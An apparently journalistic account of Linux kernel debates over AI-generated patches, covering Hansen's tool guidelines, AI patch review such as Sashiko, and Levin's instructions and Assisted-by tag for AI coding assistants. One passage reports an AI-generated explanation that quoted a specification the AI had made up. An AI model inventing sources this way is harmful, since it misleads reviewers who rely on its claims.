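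On November 11 Stoakes answered Torvalds. He wrote that having to learn Coccinelle had limited how many patches people could send, but that now "any idiot" could send hundreds that looked plausible at a glance, and maintainers had to deal with every one. Developers had once worried that Torvalds could not keep up as the project grew, and Stoakes feared the same for all maintainers. He was happy to let the old rules stand as long as the document stressed that maintainers could refuse patches in bulk and that contributors must understand every part of what they sent.

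Stoakes and Torvalds disagreed less than it appeared. Stoakes was mainly describing what Torvalds had called a change in degree. One careless patch from an LLM takes a maintainer no more work than one from a careless person, but rules that work for ten such patches may fail for a thousand. In his messages that week, Torvalds did not address how maintainers would cope with the volume.

Ts'o wrote that maintainers already ignored patches from people known for low-value work, and that more slop would make them do it more often. Developers with a good reputation would get most of the attention, because nobody could tell a promising newcomer from someone pasting in a chatbot's output. He expected the system to survive, but said newcomers might not like it. He added that maintainers could ignore everyone at a company that sent too many bad patches, as they had once done with the University of Minnesota,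 and suggested warning people of this.

Ts'o also doubted that maintainers could rely on labels to find slop, because the people flooding the kernel with it might not admit to using an LLM. On legal liability, he said he would be happier not knowing whether an LLM had helped with a patch. Although he belonged to the board that had written the guidelines, he was arguing against their central purpose.

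### The option to reject a patch outright

The draft's line about outright rejection drew objections from two directions. Brown (who signs his messages NeilBrown) wrote on November 11 that he "might be tempted towards less transparency" if he thought a maintainer might reject his patch for using a tool. He wanted the line removed so that the guidelines would not legitimize such rejections.

Stoakes thought the line did not go far enough. The draft introduced the list with "As with all contributions", but in memory management he did not feel free to reject a patch without a substantial explanation. He wrote that other developers rightly objected to blanket refusals. If maintainers were to be free to reject AI slop without such an explanation, he argued, the document should present this as an exception. Rostedt replied that maintainers could already refuse spelling corrections or checkpatch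 fixes to existing code without much thought.

Hansen answered Brown two days later. He agreed that the line might encourage an unscrupulous contributor to hide their use of a tool, but said he had not written the document for such people. He thought it would be silly to reject everything a tool had generated, and just as silly to stop a maintainer from banning a particular tool in their subsystem. "Maintainers can always say: 'No'," he wrote, adding that Torvalds could step in if they did so too often or for bad reasons.

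Hansen was right that maintainers could still refuse patches if the line were deleted. But Brown, an experienced kernel developer, was describing his own temptation to hide AI use, not that of unscrupulous strangers, and the guidelines depended on people like him to disclose it voluntarily. Deleting the line would have helped only until contributors learned which maintainers refused AI-written patches. They would then have had the same reason not to disclose.

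### What had changed by November 14

Hansen posted a third draft on November 14. These were the main changes:

| Before | November 14 | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools "undoubtedly improve developer productivity" | Tools "can increase the volume of contributions" | Brauner |
| Knowing which parts came from tools is "critical" | It is "helpful" | Brown, who said nobody critically needs to know about sed |
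| No direct instruction to understand the patch | Contributors should understand all of it and be ready to answer reviewers | Stoakes and Brown |
| Maintainers may apply extra scrutiny | They may also give the patch a lower priority than human-written work | Stoakes, in wording that Hansen offered him |
| Short prompts go in the changelog | Contributors should include them, with no place specified | Stoakes, who had mentioned cover letters |
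| Nothing about testing | Contributors should explain how they tested the patch, and with what tools | Shuah Khan, a board member |

The document now went beyond disclosure by telling contributors to understand their patches, a subject Rostedt had wanted to leave for later. This instruction also gave maintainers what they had lacked in the summer, a sentence they could point to when a contributor could not answer questions. The change to prompts made a permanent record of them less likely, because contributors could now put them in the cover letter instead.

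Hansen kept the line about outright rejection. He also kept the exemption for mechanical changes, which Pinchart, Rostedt and Torvalds had all questioned. The draft still had no tag, and Hansen did not add the warning about volume, even though Stoakes had supplied a sentence for it. He explained that some feedback was contradictory and that he could not include everything.

Hansen reposted this draft in January with minor corrections as *Documentation* patch, version 3 (2026), and Stoakes complained that his proposals had been ignored. That was not quite fair, since the new text on understanding and priority came partly from him. However, Hansen's list of changes credited Brauner, Brown, Khan and others but not Stoakes, and the document still did not tell maintainers that they could reject AI slop without discussion.

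## December 2025: the Maintainers Summit

On December 7, three days before the meeting in Tokyo, Levin emailed the mailing lists a summary of the year's discussion. It listed five points of agreement, four of disagreement and six questions. He referred to it when he opened the summit's first session, which LWN covered in *Leading items* (2025), and said there was some consensus on the following:

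- A person is accountable for every patch, whether or not an LLM helped to write it.
- Patches that a machine produces with no human involvement are not welcome.
- Maintainers can accept or reject machine-generated patches as they see fit.
- Contributors should disclose their use of tools in some way.

In July, Stoakes, who did not attend the summit, had wanted it to choose between letting maintainers opt in to AI-written patches and letting them opt out. The third point amounts to opting out, as Levin preferred, because people may send such patches without asking first and a maintainer who doesn't want them has to refuse them.

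The second point leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Levin's own demonstration patch in July had involved little more than a one-line command.

### Torvalds turns the discussion to review

Levin asked whether everyone agreed that LLMs were just more tools. Rostedt raised copyright again, and Kroah-Hartman answered that the sign-off process should cover it. Levin mentioned that some people also had ethical concerns about the effects of LLMs on the rest of the world. Arnd Bergmann, another senior maintainer, suggested distinguishing between models that developers run on their own machines and models that belong to somebody else.

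Torvalds then said the group was too focused on LLMs writing code. LLMs had not written much kernel code yet, so in his view any problems with it were hypothetical. Developers were already using LLMs for other jobs, such as finding fixes that older releases needed, picking out bugs that might deserve a CVE number (a public identifier for a security flaw), and reviewing patches.

Brauner asked how many people in the room used LLMs for coding, and about four raised their hands. That fits Torvalds's impression, but leading maintainers are a poor guide to what the other 2,000 or so contributors do. Nobody could have counted the AI-written patches in the kernel, because contributors did not have to label them. Nobody noticed the marker missing from Levin's hash table patch before it reached a released kernel, so at least one problem was real, if small. The situation soon changed, and in 2026 Torvalds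 credited AI fixes with most of the progress in one release, as Tom's Hardware reported.

Torvalds expected LLMs to start submitting kernel code at some point, and said the project would then need automated systems to review it. He added that developers had long complained about a lack of review, and that LLMs might solve that problem. In November he had not responded to Stoakes's worry about how maintainers would cope with the volume of patches. AI review now gave him an answer, provided that it was good enough.

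### The evidence offered in Tokyo

A review program gives an LLM the patch, some surrounding code and prompts that explain what to check. The LLM returns comments like those a person might send. Chris Mason, a longtime kernel developer, had published review prompts written for Claude, and others were trying them out.

Torvalds said that Morton had recently shown an AI review that was "stunning". It contained every complaint Torvalds had made about the patch, and a few more.

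Alexei Starovoitov, a BPF maintainer, said that about 60% of the automated reviews at Meta were good and another 20% had some good points. He said that less than 20% of the comments were false positives, which reported problems that did not exist.

Jens Axboe, who maintains the code for storage devices, had seen similar results with older patches. He had given three people a five-line patch that he knew to be faulty, and none of them found the bug, a reversed condition that made the code act in exactly the cases where it should not. The automated tool found it, and Axboe said that AI "always catches that stuff."

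These were remarks in a meeting, and *Leading items* reports no sample size for the Meta figures and no definition of a good review. Starovoitov's first two percentages count whole reviews and the third counts comments, so they are hard to combine. Axboe described a single patch that he already knew had a bug, so a tool that flagged every patch would have passed the same test. His example does show that human reviewers can easily miss a bug, even in five lines.

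Starovoitov also argued that mistaken reviews could be useful. They contained good questions, he said, which developers answered despite knowing that they were writing to a bot. Those answers could then help improve later reviews.

Mason was already doing this with networking patches. In one review, the LLM missed that another check made a pointer safe, so he changed his prompts on NULL pointers, which refer to nothing and can crash the kernel if code uses them. He thought this case was about as much as Claude could reason through without specific help, and he was still trying to get consistent results on it. Such corrections benefit everybody who uses the prompts.

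### Sashiko and the problem of false alarms

A larger test came in March 2026, when Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a program that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Sashiko starts from Mason's prompts but has the LLM examine each change in several stages, from different angles.

Roman Gushchin of Google tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that he had identified from the "Fixes:" lines in later repairs. It found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He attributed the improvement to better models, better prompts and a better review process.

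Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. This follows from how he chose them, because a bug that a reviewer catches before the merge never needs a "Fixes:" line. His result is good evidence that Sashiko can find bugs that people overlook, but it does not show that Sashiko is the better reviewer overall, since it may miss bugs that people catch.

The test also couldn't show how often Sashiko objects to good code, and Gushchin wrote that these false positives were much harder to measure. After checking some reviews by hand, he judged that the program was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many minor issues. He asked for help assembling a set of faultless patches to test it on.

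False alarms became a practical matter within days. Morton proposed requiring developers to respond to Sashiko's feedback on their memory management patches, and Stoakes and other maintainers objected, as Daroc Alden of LWN reported in *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Morton also said that if Sashiko failed to apply a patch series to its copy of the code, he would wait for a version it could review before taking the series. Stoakes estimated the noise at 50% and suggested waiting until the tool was right more than 90% of the time.

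Morton had a more favourable figure, a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. But *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) relays Stoakes's reply that this was a rate per review, not per comment. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose Sashiko reviews ten patches and makes five comments on each, and six of the reviews contain one correct comment while the other four contain none. The hit rate per review is 60%, but the maintainer has to read 50 comments to find 6 correct ones, and 88% of the comments are false alarms.

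This may partly explain why maintainers' impressions differed so widely. Krzysztof Kozlowski agreed that Sashiko found bugs, but in *Stop false review statements* (2026) he put its false positives at roughly 80–90%. He said he would formally object to every tag such tools produced. In the same thread, a maintainer who had been getting Sashiko's reviews for several weeks trusted them "significantly more than human reviews". This maintainer wanted an official policy and promised to ignore Kozlowski's objections until there was one.

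Neither gave a count. They may also have seen reviews of different quality, since Gushchin had warned that only some subsystems had good prompts.

By August 2026 Torvalds was calling unusually large test releases a "new normal" and attributing the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. This is stronger evidence that the tools find real problems than anyone had offered in Tokyo, because maintainers had accepted the fixes. It doesn't account for the time maintainers spent on comments that led to no changes, which was Stoakes and Kozlowski's complaint.

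### Who would pay and who would have access

Ryabitsev told the summit that he had tried some AI systems and found them far too expensive. He also worried about depending on proprietary technology. Brauner thought that employers would have to pay, or that the Linux Foundation could try to provide a review service.

Ts'o replied that the cost depended on how people used the tools. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a developer who gives the model the entire kernel will use a great many tokens. A set of review rules could reduce that number by a factor of at least five. He had used Mason's prompts with Google's Gemini and got generally good results at a relatively low cost.

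Khan was more concerned about fairness. She said that most of this work was going on inside companies and that not all developers would have equal access to the technology. Mark Brown, who helps run linux-next and is not the NeilBrown of the November discussion, worried about requiring contributors to run their patches through proprietary tools, to which some would surely object. Axboe suggested that subsystem maintainers run the tools instead.

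Axboe's arrangement spares contributors the expense and lets them avoid using a product they object to, but somebody still has to pay. In 2026 it was mostly large companies:

- Google provided the computing for Sashiko, which ran on Gemini. Gushchin's team made the program open source and transferred ownership of it to the Linux Foundation.
- The networking developers had a separate review bot that ran on Claude Opus, according to the discussion of a *docs* patch (2026) that proposed documenting these tools.
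- In August, Kicinski announced that there was a budget for using Meta's LLMs to review patches, as Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports. The system ran several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems.

This partly answered Khan, because a volunteer's patch could get the same automated review as one from a large company. But a developer with a paid account could still run a review in private and fix any faults before anyone else saw them. That advantage would matter more under a rule like Morton's, which would require authors to answer the bot's comments.

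### The BitKeeper precedent

Corbet, who was at the session for LWN, reminded the group that the kernel community had abruptly lost a proprietary tool 20 years earlier. Kernel developers had begun using BitKeeper in 2002 to track changes to the source code. Its owner, BitMover, let open source projects use it for free on condition that its users did not work on a competing product. Several prominent developers refused to use it because of the license.

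In April 2005 BitMover announced it would withdraw the free version of BitKeeper. It blamed Andrew Tridgell, a developer who was writing a program to read BitKeeper's records of past changes. Tridgell worked for the same organization as Torvalds and Morton, and BitMover refused to give or sell licenses to anyone employed there. Torvalds wrote a replacement, Git, which the kernel still uses.

Corbet expected something similar to happen with AI. He argued that the companies would have to raise their prices significantly to reach their revenue targets, and that if kernel developers depended on the tools by then, their work would suffer.

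Torvalds called the possibility of losing AI tools a "non-argument". The community did not have them yet, he said, so losing them later would only put it back where it was. Until then, it should take advantage of the technology industry's willingness to waste billions of dollars on getting people to use them. He said that having the tools for even a couple of years would help.

His reply holds only if developers do not change how they work in the meantime. If maintainers accept more patches because a tool checks them, or stop looking for the kinds of mistakes it usually finds, they will be worse off without it than they were in 2025. Starovoitov said in the same session that a problem at GitHub had recently interrupted the BPF reviews for three days. He said this "felt devastating" and that he had waited for the service to return because it was better at reviewing than he was. Torvalds himself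 thought the project would need automated review once LLMs were submitting code.

Losing an AI reviewer would disrupt the project less than losing BitKeeper did, though. Developers relied on BitKeeper to manage the source code, so they had to replace it quickly, while an AI reviewer only adds comments. The prompts are public, and Ts'o had already used them with a different company's model, so changing suppliers should be fairly easy. An industry-wide price rise would be harder to escape, because kernel developers could not build their own leading LLM the way Torvalds wrote Git to replace BitKeeper.

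The project takes more care over its other infrastructure. In another session that day, Ryabitsev said he tries to keep copies of the data behind kernel development widely distributed, so people can keep working if kernel.org goes down. He had also spent a lot of time defending the site against programs collecting LLM training data. At the same time, he was trying, without much success, to add LLMs to b4, his tool for handling emailed patches. By March, according to Gushchin, Ryabitsev was adding support for Sashiko to b4.

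### Disclosure without a fixed form

Near the end of the session, Levin asked whether the proposed Assisted-by tag should apply to all tools or only to LLMs. Torvalds first discussed reviews, saying he wanted links to those written by LLMs but saw no need for a special tag to credit them. Ts'o agreed, because people have to read a review to decide whether it makes sense, but pointed out that many AI reviews never appear in public. Starovoitov said that BPF's AI reviews appeared as email replies to the patches.

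Cook did not care which tag the project chose for patches, but he wanted to know what to use. Torvalds answered that no tag was needed, since developers could put the information in the changelog. Ryabitsev suggested placing it below the three hyphens, and Bergmann preferred the changelog. Developers had discussed the same options in July.

Torvalds told the group that it was over-thinking the problem and should experiment to see what worked. He said the community should encourage people to disclose their use of tools but not make hard rules about how.

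Ts'o repeated his doubt that everyone would admit to using an LLM. Williams replied that rules would at least show that the community valued transparency. Levin added that AI tools, unlike people, follow instructions, so they would comply with a disclosure rule if the documentation included one. Williams then jokingly suggested requiring every changelog to mention leprechauns. This would be a way to catch undisclosed AI use, since a model might follow a rule that most people would ignore.

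Levin's idea works only if the assistant reads the kernel's documentation and the developer leaves the tag in place. It would not work for someone who copies code from a chatbot that has never read the rules. In July, Babka had pointed out a similar gap in Levin's instructions.

Near the end of the session, Levin promised to add instructions to the kernel's documentation telling LLM tools to use the Assisted-by tag, though he would not try to enforce them. He later cited the summit's consensus as his authority for the assistants document. That consensus clearly supported disclosure, but it supported the tag less clearly, because Torvalds had told the meeting that the project did not need one.

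## January 2026: Torvalds and Stoakes argue over "just a tool"

Attendees at the Maintainers Summit had agreed that maintainers could refuse machine-generated patches, but the tool guidelines were still a draft. On January 6, Hansen posted the fourth version, mislabelled as the third, with Reviewed-by tags from eight developers. Developers wrote dozens of messages about it over the next week and argued mostly about whether to add a few sentences at the end.

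### Stoakes's request and the case for waiting

Stoakes replied on January 7, largely repeating his November argument that LLMs let people send a whole patch series with little or no knowledge. He called Torvalds's view that AI is just another tool a "cute interpretation". He wanted the guidelines to state openly that LLMs are different from other tools and to tell maintainers they could dismiss slop without further discussion.

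He also repeated his objection to the draft's line about outright rejection, since other developers expect a technical reason for rejecting a patch. He added that the memory management subsystem merges patches unless a reviewer objects, so a maintainer there who has no time to read a series can't leave it unanswered.

Hansen wanted to keep the rules simple. The simplest response to LLMs, he wrote, was "to pray that our existing rules will suffice", and he thought they were working for now. He accepted that a new tool could change that any day. He also saw nothing wrong with rejecting patches outright. For example, he would feel free to turn down a fix generated by checkpatch for a file where the script had often been wrong.

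Stoakes answered that nobody minds when a maintainer refuses a checkpatch fix, because such fixes are trivial and easy to recognize, but an LLM can write an entire new feature, which looks like serious work and seems to call for a serious reply. Rostedt said that if a series was slop, Stoakes could surely find plenty of technical reasons to reject it. Stoakes replied that this was the problem, since he would have to read the series to find them. He had the stronger argument here, because maintainers who must give a technical reason have to spend the time he wanted to save before they can reject a series.

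Stoakes had less evidence that the existing rules were failing. Rostedt asked him more than once whether slop had become a real problem for the kernel. Stoakes said memory management was receiving more of it, but gave no figures. Rostedt had learned from a decade on the Technical Advisory Board to deal with actual problems rather than feared ones, especially when the rules were easy to update. Stoakes doubted that anyone would update them quickly. A few days later Corbet, who maintains the documentation, said he would be "highly reluctant" to change the rules without a strong sense of consensus, which suggests that updating them would be harder than Rostedt thought.

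Practice also differed between subsystems. Andrew Lunn, who reviews many networking patches, said he already dismissed all but one of an inexperienced author's patches and used that one to teach. Some of those authors became regular developers, and others gave up. He saw no need for a special rule about LLMs. Stoakes replied, "LLMs don't change the problem, they change the magnitude." Torvalds had said much the same in November.

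Bottomley defended the comparison with other tools by pointing out that people still call chainsaws tools even though loggers can use them to clear the Amazon. He wrote that the kernel could start by treating AI like any other tool and move on if it caused far more trouble than it solved. Developers had once tried compiling the kernel as C++ and given up. They could do that because they controlled how they built the kernel, but they can't stop strangers from using LLMs. Stoakes answered that the existing norms were designed for spoons and might not suit a chainsaw.

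### Torvalds's reply

Stoakes had also written that calling LLMs just another tool amounted to saying the kernel was immune to the harm they had done elsewhere, which seemed to him "a silly position". Torvalds replied that afternoon, "No. Your position is the silly one," and called talking about AI slop "just plain stupid".

Torvalds argued that documentation cannot stop people who send slop, because they will not label it. He said documentation is for "good actors", and that anyone who expects more from it is naive or wants to make a statement. He also did not want kernel documentation to take sides between people who think the sky is falling and people who think AI will revolutionize software engineering, so he "strongly" wanted the guidelines to treat AI as just a tool.

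Fourteen minutes later, Hansen reported that he had talked to Stoakes in an online chat. He had thought Stoakes wanted a very different document, but Stoakes wanted much more modest changes and planned to send them as a patch. Torvalds may have assumed the same, since nobody had yet seen the wording.

### Whether the reply answered Stoakes

Torvalds was probably right about labels, and Ts'o had made the same prediction in November. But Stoakes wrote the next morning that he had never expected a document to solve the problem of slop. He wanted one to cite when he rejected a patch series, and to stop the technology press from gleefully reporting that the kernel now accepted AI patches.

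Torvalds's argument does not defeat the first purpose, because a maintainer can cite a rule after a patch arrives, whether or not the sender has read the rule or labelled the patch. But if the rule is about AI, a missing label matters, because the sender can deny having used AI. Stoakes had wanted to be able to tell people that their work appeared to be AI slop and that the kernel could not accept it. Williams asked what would happen when such an accusation was false, and whether "hunting for slop" was how maintainers should spend their time. Stoakes agreed that nobody wanted a witch hunt. A rule against patches that the sender can't explain avoids this problem, because it applies however the sender wrote them.

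Torvalds also left out people who send slop in good faith. Dan Carpenter, who uses automated checks to find kernel bugs, said the senders he had come across were "not bad actors". Someone had seen a TODO note in a file and thought AI could deal with it. The result compiled, had the right format and came with a confident changelog, so they sent it. Carpenter imagined the guidelines helping a company's AI team that had no kernel developers and believed it was being useful.

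Rostedt replied that those people probably wouldn't read the document. Corbet's later experience supports him, because many contributors left out the Assisted-by tag without knowing it existed. The guidelines were therefore unlikely to prevent much slop, even from well-meaning people, but Stoakes could still quote them to whoever submitted it.

Pinchart also thought it was worth having rules to show to developers acting in good faith, but he cared more about the message the text would send to maintainers. He wondered whether some of them increasingly feared being forced or overruled. Such a fear would help explain why Stoakes wanted written permission for something Lunn and Rostedt already did.

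Torvalds's message dismissed the wish to make a statement as a bad reason for documentation, but otherwise did not directly address press coverage. By January 9 Stoakes could point to articles about the argument in The Register and Phoronix. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* took its headline from Torvalds, as did Red Hot Cyber's *Linus Torvalds on AI Coding* (2026), published on January 11 with the words "It's Just Another Tool".

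Stoakes was right that reporters would pick up that phrase. But they took it from Torvalds's emails, and they would very likely have quoted an insult from him rather than a stern paragraph in the guidelines. Rostedt was less worried about the effect on readers, because most of the comments he saw under the articles came from people who thought AI was overhyped. Nobody measured whether the coverage brought in more patches.

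Torvalds had a good practical case for neutrality. Developers disagreed about AI, the tools were changing quickly, and a document that took a side might soon have looked foolish. Six months later, Torvalds took a side himself, calling AI "clearly a useful" tool (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Rostedt thought the guidelines could treat AI as just another tool even if LLMs posed a new danger. He wrote that he did not think AI was just another tool, "but in this document it is". The guidelines covered everything from sed scripts to LLMs, and he feared that people who used checkpatch or Coccinelle would ignore a text that seemed to be about AI. He did not object to a separate, harsher document on AI slop and invited Stoakes to write one.

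### Agreeing on the wording

Stoakes sent his proposed change on January 8. It added eight lines to the end of the guidelines:

- Contributors who used tools to generate a series entirely automatically should expect additional scrutiny.
- Maintainers would "not tolerate 'slop'", and contributors had to understand and be able to defend everything they sent.
- If they could not, maintainers might reject the series outright.

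Bottomley wanted to delete the phrase about slop because "slop" was a new word and the phrase gave readers nothing to act on. Stoakes thought the word mattered because everything else in the document was "far too gently worded". Bottomley then suggested a general warning that a tool's output could be "incorrect or inappropriate", which Stoakes accepted.

Developers kept bringing up the word "slop" anyway. Levin asked how bad a mistake had to be before it became slop. Serge Hallyn, another developer, said he could only guess what the word meant. Matthew Wilcox answered with links showing that Merriam-Webster had made it the word of the year for 2025. Bottomley replied that hardly anyone under 30 would know what "chad", the word of the year for 2000, had meant. Carpenter eventually gave a workable definition of slop as what results when someone produces too many patches to check before sending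 them. This also covers careless use of older tools. He recalled people who had automatically reformatted an entire driver and clearly not looked at the result.

Levin, Hansen and Miguel Ojeda, a member of the Technical Advisory Board, also pointed out that the kernel's documentation already told contributors to understand their code. The draft said the same. Stoakes did not dispute that, but he thought the draft's many uses of "can" and "might" made it read like a polite request. He wanted the expectation stated firmly in one place he could send people to.

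Hansen tried a shorter version without the line about scrutiny because, he said, someone might argue that it did not apply to them if a tool had generated only part of their series. He preferred to say that scrutiny would increase with the amount a tool had generated. Rostedt thought this sounded "grumpy" and suggested requiring contributors to show that they had checked generated code. Carpenter disagreed about the tone: "It's better to have a grumpy document, instead of grumpy emails." He proposed an opening paragraph that ended with "NO AI SLOP!"

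Stoakes's text explained what maintainers might do with a patch that its sender could not defend. Axboe suggested telling contributors not to send such patches at all, since he had "ZERO interest" in code that its own author did not understand. On January 9, Stoakes combined this with Hansen's sliding scale and added that maintainers could reject such work without detailed review.

Carpenter called the new version too subtle. In practice, he said, a maintainer who suspected slop would reject all fifteen patches rather than search through them for good ones. Rostedt liked the new version because it described how he already treated tools. He checked their output more carefully than human work because tools went wrong in cases he did not expect.

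Morton was more concerned about losing bug reports. He had not yet seen LLMs produce useful kernel changes, but he thought they were becoming good at finding bugs. He would treat a poor AI-written fix as a bug report, delete the patch and fix the problem in the usual way. He asked the others not to discourage such reports by accident. Within months many AI-written fixes were good enough to merge, which made his warning more important. The new text does not mention bug reports, so a maintainer who uses it to reject a series unread could miss a real bug.

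Hansen accepted the compromise and posted a new version on January 12. *[PATCH] [v5] Documentation*, Hansen (2026) described the passage as "very close" to Stoakes's text. He said it was meant for people who worried that the document would not let maintainers act forcefully enough against large numbers of bad contributions.

Carpenter now found it too harsh. He wrote that, in context, the demand to "defend" everything sounded "even more sinister and threatening" than his own over-the-top proposal. His new draft asked people to review their patches before posting them, and to get help first if they lacked the expertise. It also welcomed bug reports, which would have addressed Morton's concern. Hansen agreed with most of the draft but thought it was general advice that belonged elsewhere. He took one idea from it, that maintainers might ask for extra testing of generated work.

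Williams told Hansen to "ship it", but he liked Carpenter's advice and suggested making it a rule for all patches in another document. Contributors would generally have to show that they could review a patch as complex as their own before expecting the community's attention. Levin checked the proposal against releases 6.12 to 6.18. A third of all contributors, 1,902 people, had made only one change, and only 177 of them were credited with a Reviewed-by tag. He concluded that the rule would have kept out more than 1,700 people. Some of them could probably have reviewed a patch but never had, yet a rule against slop could still easily exclude ordinary newcomers.

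### The January 6 draft and the final text

The guidelines grew from 97 lines to 109. The main differences between the January 6 draft and the final text, Hansen's *Documentation*, were these:

| January 6 | Final text | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts "AI tooling" used for menial tasks | Exempts "tooling" | Corbet, who noticed that the draft otherwise avoided the word "AI" |
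| Maintainers may review generated work more closely or later than other work | They may also ask for extra testing | Hansen, after Carpenter raised testing |
| Maintainers may ask questions until they "feel comfortable" that the sender understands the code | Until they can "be assured" of it | Stoakes had called the old wording weak |
| Does not link scrutiny to the amount generated | Contributors should expect scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated" | Stoakes and Hansen |
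| Contributors should understand their patches and be ready to answer reviewers | They must also be able to defend everything, or not send it | Stoakes and Axboe |
| Maintainers may reject a contribution outright | They are also entitled to reject undefended work "without detailed review" | Stoakes |

Stoakes got the text he wanted to cite and added his Reviewed-by tag. Writing as ljs, he called the text "emphatic enough to achieve what I wanted". He did not get the word "slop", a statement that LLMs differ from other tools, or a place at the top of the document.

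Torvalds got a document that takes no position on AI. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* uses the term "AI" only once, in an example about a changelog. Rostedt kept the rules general enough to cover checkpatch and Coccinelle. The document still includes the line about asking how a model was trained. Paul McKenney, another senior developer, had approved the draft because that line covered his concerns about copyright.

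The right to reject work without detailed review saves maintainers less time than it seems to. It applies when contributors cannot defend what they sent, so a maintainer who follows the text strictly has to question them first. When Carpenter once asked a contributor how they knew a claim was true, the next version of the patch came with a long AI-generated explanation that quoted a specification the AI had made up. Stoakes expected such explanations to be fairly easy to spot, but somebody still has to read them. A maintainer in a hurry can instead rely on the older line about outright rejection, which doesn't have this condition.

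Torvalds's point about labels is a bigger problem for the sentence on scrutiny. Maintainers usually don't know how much of a patch a tool generated unless the sender tells them, and the new sentence adds to the temptation Brown had described in November to keep quiet about it.

### When the guidelines became official

Hansen sent the sixth and final version on January 19, and Corbet applied it to his documentation tree the next day. Corbet had already added Levin's instructions for AI assistants, although Babka had asked in July for the rules for people to go in first. Torvalds merged both documents into the main kernel on February 10, 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst* (2026). They were part of a larger set of documentation changes for Linux 7.0.

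The permanent changelog contains more of the argument than usual because Hansen typed two hyphens instead of three above his notes on the different versions, so the software kept them. The notes include the phrase "AI slop", which the guidelines avoid, and credit Stoakes for the new passage. The file's history shows only one further change through the summer (The Linux kernel, 2026). In July, Stoakes linked the guidelines and the instructions for AI assistants to each other, so that people who found one document would see the other.

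## April 2026: the rules that shipped with Linux 7.0

Levin had promised the Maintainers Summit that he would write instructions for AI tools, and he sent them three days later, on December 13, 2025. His *README* patch added 33 lines to the README, the top-level file in the source code that points different groups of readers to the documentation they need. It added AI coding assistants to those groups, alongside maintainers, hardware vendors and others.

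Corbet replied on December 22 that he would not insist on his objection, but he expected the instructions to grow until they dominated a file "intended for humans". He suggested a separate document, with a single line in the README telling AI tools to follow it rigorously.

Levin sent a new version the next day. Its *docs* patch put the instructions in a 59-line file, coding-assistants.rst. This version added 12 lines to the README instead of one, beginning with the word "CRITICAL" and including an instruction that any LLM "MUST read and follow" the new document before contributing.

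Levin also revised the rules as he moved them:

- In the first version, the person submitting the code was responsible for the sign-off. The second version spelled out four duties, including reviewing all AI-generated code and "taking full responsibility for the contribution".
- In the first version, contributions had to "comply with GPL-2.0-only licensing". In the second, code had to be compatible with that license, which is more accurate because parts of the kernel, such as much of the graphics code, are under the MIT license.
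- The second version gave a reason for the Assisted-by tag, which was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process".

That reason is narrower than the ones developers gave in 2025, when they wanted a record to help find faulty code, audit security and deal with copyright claims. The document mentions none of these uses.

Corbet liked the new version and said he would apply it "if nobody screams". On January 6 he wrote, "Nobody screamed ... applied, thanks." The two weeks in between included Christmas and New Year. The changelog has sign-offs from Levin and Corbet but no Reviewed-by tags. Hansen's tool guidelines, which he also reposted on January 6, already had eight Reviewed-by tags and still set off a week of argument. The lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that maintainers agreed with Levin's text, especially since Torvalds had told the summit that no tag for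 AI-assisted code was needed.

### What happened in April

News sites reported the rules in April 2026 as if the project had just adopted them. The kernel's records show that this happened earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 6 | Corbet adds the assistants document to his documentation tree |
| February 9, afternoon, US Eastern time | Corbet asks Torvalds to pull the documentation changes for Linux 7.0, including both documents |
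| February 9, 8:53 p.m., US Pacific time | Torvalds merges them into the main kernel |
| April 12 | Torvalds releases Linux 7.0 |

The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates the merge to February 10, which was already the date in Universal Time. The online kernel documentation included the text by February, so anyone could read the rules about two months before the release.

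The two documents first appeared in a numbered release in April. Nobody made a new decision about AI that month. Corbet had applied the text of the assistants document in January, and it stayed the same through at least version 7.0.10, a later maintenance release.

When Torvalds (2026) mentioned AI in his release announcement, *Linux 7.0*, he was talking about bugs. The last week before the release had brought many small fixes, and he suspected that AI tools would "keep finding corner cases for us for a while".

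### The rules

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, first points AI tools to the existing guides on the development process, coding style and submitting patches. The rest of the page covers licensing, sign-offs and attribution.

All code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, which means version 2 of the GPL and no later version. This excludes some open source code as well as proprietary code. For example, a contributor can't copy a function from a program available only under version 3. Files must also carry the right SPDX identifier, a standard line that names the license.

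AI agents "MUST NOT" add Signed-off-by tags, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch has to:

- review all the AI-generated code
- make sure that it meets the licensing requirements
- add their own Signed-off-by tag
- take full responsibility for the contribution

Most of this restates what a sign-off already meant. The duty to review the code goes further, because the DCO covers the right to submit a patch and the public record of it but doesn't require the signer to have read the code.

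Contributions "should" also include an Assisted-by tag in this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The agent name is the assistant or other AI tool, and the model version identifies the LLM behind it. An assistant can often run several models, so the name alone would not show which one wrote the code. The square brackets mark optional entries for specialized analysis programs, such as Coccinelle or Sparse, which checks C code for certain kinds of mistake. Contributors should leave out basic tools such as compilers and text editors.

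Levin's example in the document is:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

In August 2025 he had joined the two names with a hyphen, as "Claude-claude-3-opus-20240229". Model names contain hyphens themselves, so the colon makes it easier for a person or a script to find where the agent's name ends.

At the summit, Levin had asked whether the tag should apply to all tools or only to LLMs. His format mostly limits it to LLMs. The first position is for an AI agent, and contributors can list tools such as Coccinelle after it, but they have no way to fill in the tag for a patch made with Coccinelle alone. The format also leaves out Levin's earlier suggestion to list every tool, including compilers.

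The ban on AI sign-offs is a firm rule ("must not"), while the Assisted-by tag is a recommendation ("should"). The README is stricter about attribution than the other file, listing it among the "essential requirements" that "all AI tools must comply with".

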